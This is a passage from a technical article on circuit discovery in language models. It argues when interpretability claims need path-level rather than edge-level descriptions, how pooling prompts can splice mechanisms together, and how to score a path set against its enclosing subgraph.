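Edges also suit a map of which components communicate. If the claim is only that one head influences another, it doesn't matter where the first head's signal came from, so spliced paths don't make the claim false. A map of edges can also show what passes a given depth of the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) draws lines across the graph of a small transformer so that the edges crossing each line are together enough to produce the output.

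Comparisons on a benchmark such as MIB call for edges too, since it can't score paths.

### Claims that need paths

A claim about an end-to-end mechanism needs to be stated as paths if different signals pass through the same component to different recipients. In the later induction hypotheses, for example, the first-layer heads feed both the key and the value, but with different tokens for each.

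By the splice criterion, a component that serves two purposes requires paths only when each purpose has its own sources and its own recipients.

A targeted knockout is meant to disable one mechanism and leave others working, so it usually also needs a circuit stated as paths. In the three-component network, cutting all six edges of the enclosing subgraph disabled seven of the eight paths, although the claim was about only two of them. A knockout also needs a control, which is a behaviour that should survive the removal.

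### What does each kind of claim cost?

Testing an edge subgraph requires at most two outputs from each component, one from the counterfactual run and one from the patched run. Testing a path set can require more, because different incoming paths can be important depending on which route they follow from the component to the model's output. Routes with the same set of important incoming paths can share one component output, but each different set needs its own.

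In the three-component network, the claimed paths were x → f₀ → f₁ → Y and x → f₁ → f₂ → Y. Testing them takes five function evaluations: two of f₀, two of f₁ and one of f₂. Testing the enclosing subgraph takes four, because f₁ is evaluated only once and its output goes to both f₂ and Y.

A component on m important paths needs at most m + 1 outputs, because at most m routes out of it have an important incoming path and all the other routes can share the counterfactual output. A hypothesis with a few dozen paths therefore takes little compute to test, and most of the effort goes into finding it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and left open whether it scales to the largest models.

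Which description is shorter depends on the circuit. Suppose a network has an input, ten layers of two components, and an output, and everything in each layer feeds everything in the next. This network has 40 edges and 1,024 paths. Edges are the better description if every path matters, but if only three paths matter, listing those three is shorter and excludes the rest. Researchers can also describe many paths with one rule, such as "from the last three tokens, through any first-layer head, to the query".

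A hypothesis stated as paths can more easily fit a few prompts by accident, because paths can express more circuits than edges can. With four components, specifying one of the 65,536 path sets takes 16 yes-or-no choices, while specifying one of the 3,904 that edges can express takes about 12.

Edges can also fit a few prompts too closely. Wu and Barez describe a name-completion prompt for which EAP-IG found no small circuit that worked. Small circuits did exist, since those it found on paraphrases of the prompt worked on the original, but the scores from the single prompt were too noisy to reveal them. Wu and Barez therefore developed a search based on sampling. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it found circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges that recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average. On the astronomy questions, plain EAP-IG needed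 about 25.9% of the edges of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct just to beat a random selection.

Each of these circuits explains only one question, so it can't be used to support claims about others. When a circuit is meant to cover a whole task, resampling the prompts can reveal unreliable edges. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) does this to discard edges whose scores change sign between resamples.

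### What happens when researchers pool prompts?

Most searches average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges. Averaging reduces noise, but it can also combine different mechanisms in one circuit.

Suppose some prompts use the path A–M–C and others use B–M–D. Pooling their edges gives a circuit with A–M, B–M, M–C and M–D, which also contains the paths A–M–D and B–M–C that no prompt uses. If these two extra paths don't affect the model's output on any prompt, the pooled circuit can still reproduce that output, so a good score doesn't show that the prompts share a mechanism.

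Pooling the paths instead of the edges avoids the splices, because the list contains only A–M–C and B–M–D. The researcher still has to record which prompts use which path. The paths also have to come from separate prompts. Chen and colleagues pruned the network once per ten texts, so a path in one of their subgraphs may join edges that different texts needed.

Averaging can also hide a rare mechanism. An edge with an effect of 10 on 5% of prompts and no effect on the rest has an average effect of 0.5, so it ranks below an edge with an effect of 1 on every prompt. If an edge's effect is positive on some prompts and negative on others, its average can be zero.

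Circuits for different prompts can share most of their heads and MLP blocks and still differ in which neurons they use inside those blocks. Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, keeping the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks. The components that appeared in at least half of the examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. For individual MLP neurons, the corresponding figure was only 3.9%.

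### Can one task involve several mechanisms?

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether one can tell from a circuit's score that it mixes mechanisms. They combined pairs of tasks and searched each combination for a single circuit. One pair was addition and entity binding, in which the model has to recall, for example, which object is in box D. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the top 5% of edges. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches its performance on counterfactual inputs.

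| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits barely worked on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit may also contain complete paths that are in neither separate circuit, because a path can enter a component along an edge found only in one and leave along an edge found only in the other. Rai and colleagues did not count such paths.

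They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant. They used 200 held-out prompts to check whether one variant's circuit worked about as well on another variant as that variant's own circuit did. They counted a shortfall as a failure only if it exceeded the variation they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

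Across three models, 136 pairs of variants gave these results:

- in 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant;
- in 86 pairs, only one circuit did;
- in 7 pairs, neither did.

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to recall an object from a list. The circuit for the first item scored 0.93 on prompts about that item and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

The seven failures in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only partly overlap. The overlap between edge sets predicted these results only weakly, with a median of 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed in both directions, 0.55 for the one-way pairs and 0.54 for the pairs that worked both ways.

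Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method records which edges account for 99% of the total score on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar edges, and finds one circuit per cluster. It placed the two variants in different clusters for all seven pairs. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, whereas random grouping separated the variants in only two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

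In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt. For each important case of a head attending to a token, they split the outputs of earlier components into parts along the directions the head responds to. They then remove the most influential parts until the head stops attending to the token. The removed parts become the circuit's edges, so each edge specifies a particular signal as well as a sender and a receiver. The method needs one ordinary run of the model and no counterfactual input.

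They applied it to name-completion prompts with 15 wordings and two orders of names. The answer is the first name in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and the second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clusters, one for each order. Those in Pythia-160M, another small language model, formed more, smaller clusters, mostly by wording.

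Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copies the answer to the output for both orders, but it receives different signals. When the answer comes second, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated procedure labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer comes first, this signal can't identify it, and head 9.9 relies on broader signs of parallel structure.

Pooling these prompts would attach both sets of sources to head 9.9. If the head's only important continuation is its direct edge to the logits, pooling creates no spliced paths there, because every path leaves the head along that edge. The pooled circuit still wouldn't show which sources matter for which order, and splices could also arise at earlier components with several recipients.

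These traces are not complete input-to-output paths, because the method doesn't identify what made an MLP layer produce its signal. The descriptions also come from a language model and could be wrong. However, the traces allow a more precise knockout than cutting an edge. Removing selected signals often changed task performance while hardly changing the direction of the residual stream.

Circuits with different edges don't always implement different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept a copying task fixed and varied only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The paper ran ACDC three times in each of five conditions on five models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges, but edges found only for one group also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most groups recovered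 at least 99% of circuit performance.

The same tests did find a difference when the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules. Their negative result for copying doesn't rule out advantages of less than about one to three percentage points, or differences between token positions or between features inside a component. To claim separate mechanisms, researchers should therefore show that a circuit found on one group of prompts fails on the other, as Rai and colleagues did for seven pairs.

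### How to compare a path set with its enclosing subgraph

A researcher who has a possible explanation can check whether edges are adequate as follows:

1. Score the edges on one set of prompts and keep the strongest candidates. If a circuit found on some of the prompts fails on others, analyse those groups separately.
2. List every complete path that the explanation needs.
3. Form the enclosing subgraph from the edges of these paths, and list the spliced paths it adds.
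4. Score the path set and the subgraph on held-out pairs of inputs. Use the same graph and the same measure for both, and take all replacement values from one counterfactual run.
5. Inspect the difference on individual examples, then add the spliced paths to the path set one at a time.

The score should penalise outputs that are too strong as well as too weak, because the added paths can push the output past the model's own. Wu and Barez give an example in which the model's preference for the right answer was −0.04 on the original question and −0.16 on the altered one. A circuit with a preference of 0.10 scored 2.15 on the usual scale, where 1 is a perfect match. Their alternative score is zero, because the circuit misses the model's original preference by more than the difference between the model's preferences on the two questions. For a single prompt, this score equals the proportion explained,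 with negative values set to zero.

Whether a difference is large depends on how much the scores vary between samples of prompts. The researcher can estimate this variation by resampling the held-out examples, much as Rai and colleagues did for their transfer tests.

Suppose, with invented scores, that the claimed paths are x → A → M → C → Y and x → B → M → D → Y. Their enclosing subgraph has eight edges and four paths. Changing the whole input changes the output by 10, and all effects are additive.

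| Paths kept | Network 1: proportion explained | Network 2: proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| The two claimed paths | 70% | 90% |
| Claimed paths and A–M–D | 90% | 80% |
| Claimed paths and B–M–C | 70% | 60% |
| All four (enclosing subgraph) | 90% | 90% |

In network 1, the subgraph scores 20 points higher than the path set, and A–M–D accounts for the entire difference. The researcher should either add this path to the explanation or keep the original two paths and report their score of 70%, not the subgraph's 90%. Adding the path would give an explanation with three of the four paths, which edges can't express in the present graph.

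Splitting M into a separate node for each token position might help. If A's signal passes through M only at the fifth token and B's only at the ninth, edges can connect A through M to both C and D, and B only to D. These edges express exactly the three paths.

Splitting M's query, key and value inputs can remove routes that enter through an input the explanation doesn't use. This alone can't separate the two claimed paths, because all three inputs feed the same output. If position doesn't distinguish the paths either, the researcher can copy M or state the circuit as paths.

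In network 2, the path set and the subgraph both score 90%, so the researcher can report the subgraph, which is easier to compare with other circuits. The scores are equal because the two paths the subgraph adds cancel: A–M–D contributes 3 and B–M–C contributes −3. The claimed paths contribute 9 of the 10, so adding only A–M–D would give 12, and adding only B–M–C would give 6. On other prompts, the two effects might not cancel.

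Adding paths one at a time exposes this cancellation, but it can miss paths that matter only in combination. A careful test would also add paths in pairs if there are few enough.

### Has anyone measured the difference?

No published study appears to have scored a path set and its enclosing subgraph on the same trained model, so the size of the difference in real circuits is unknown. Brunello and colleagues searched for paths but scored only the edges on a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues removed paths without testing the corresponding subgraph.

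The closest measurement comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which compares circuits that keep only the selected edges with larger versions that keep every outgoing edge of any component where a selected edge starts. The larger versions were up to 85 percentage points more accurate, so extra connections can make a circuit look much better than the claim it is supposed to test. However, the larger versions add new edges, whereas an enclosing subgraph adds only new combinations of edges already in the claim, so the 85-point difference is not an estimate of the effect of splicing.

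The All-Positional induction hypothesis would be a practical place to start. Its model has only two attention layers, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues have released their path-patching software, and the path set already has a published score of 48.6%.
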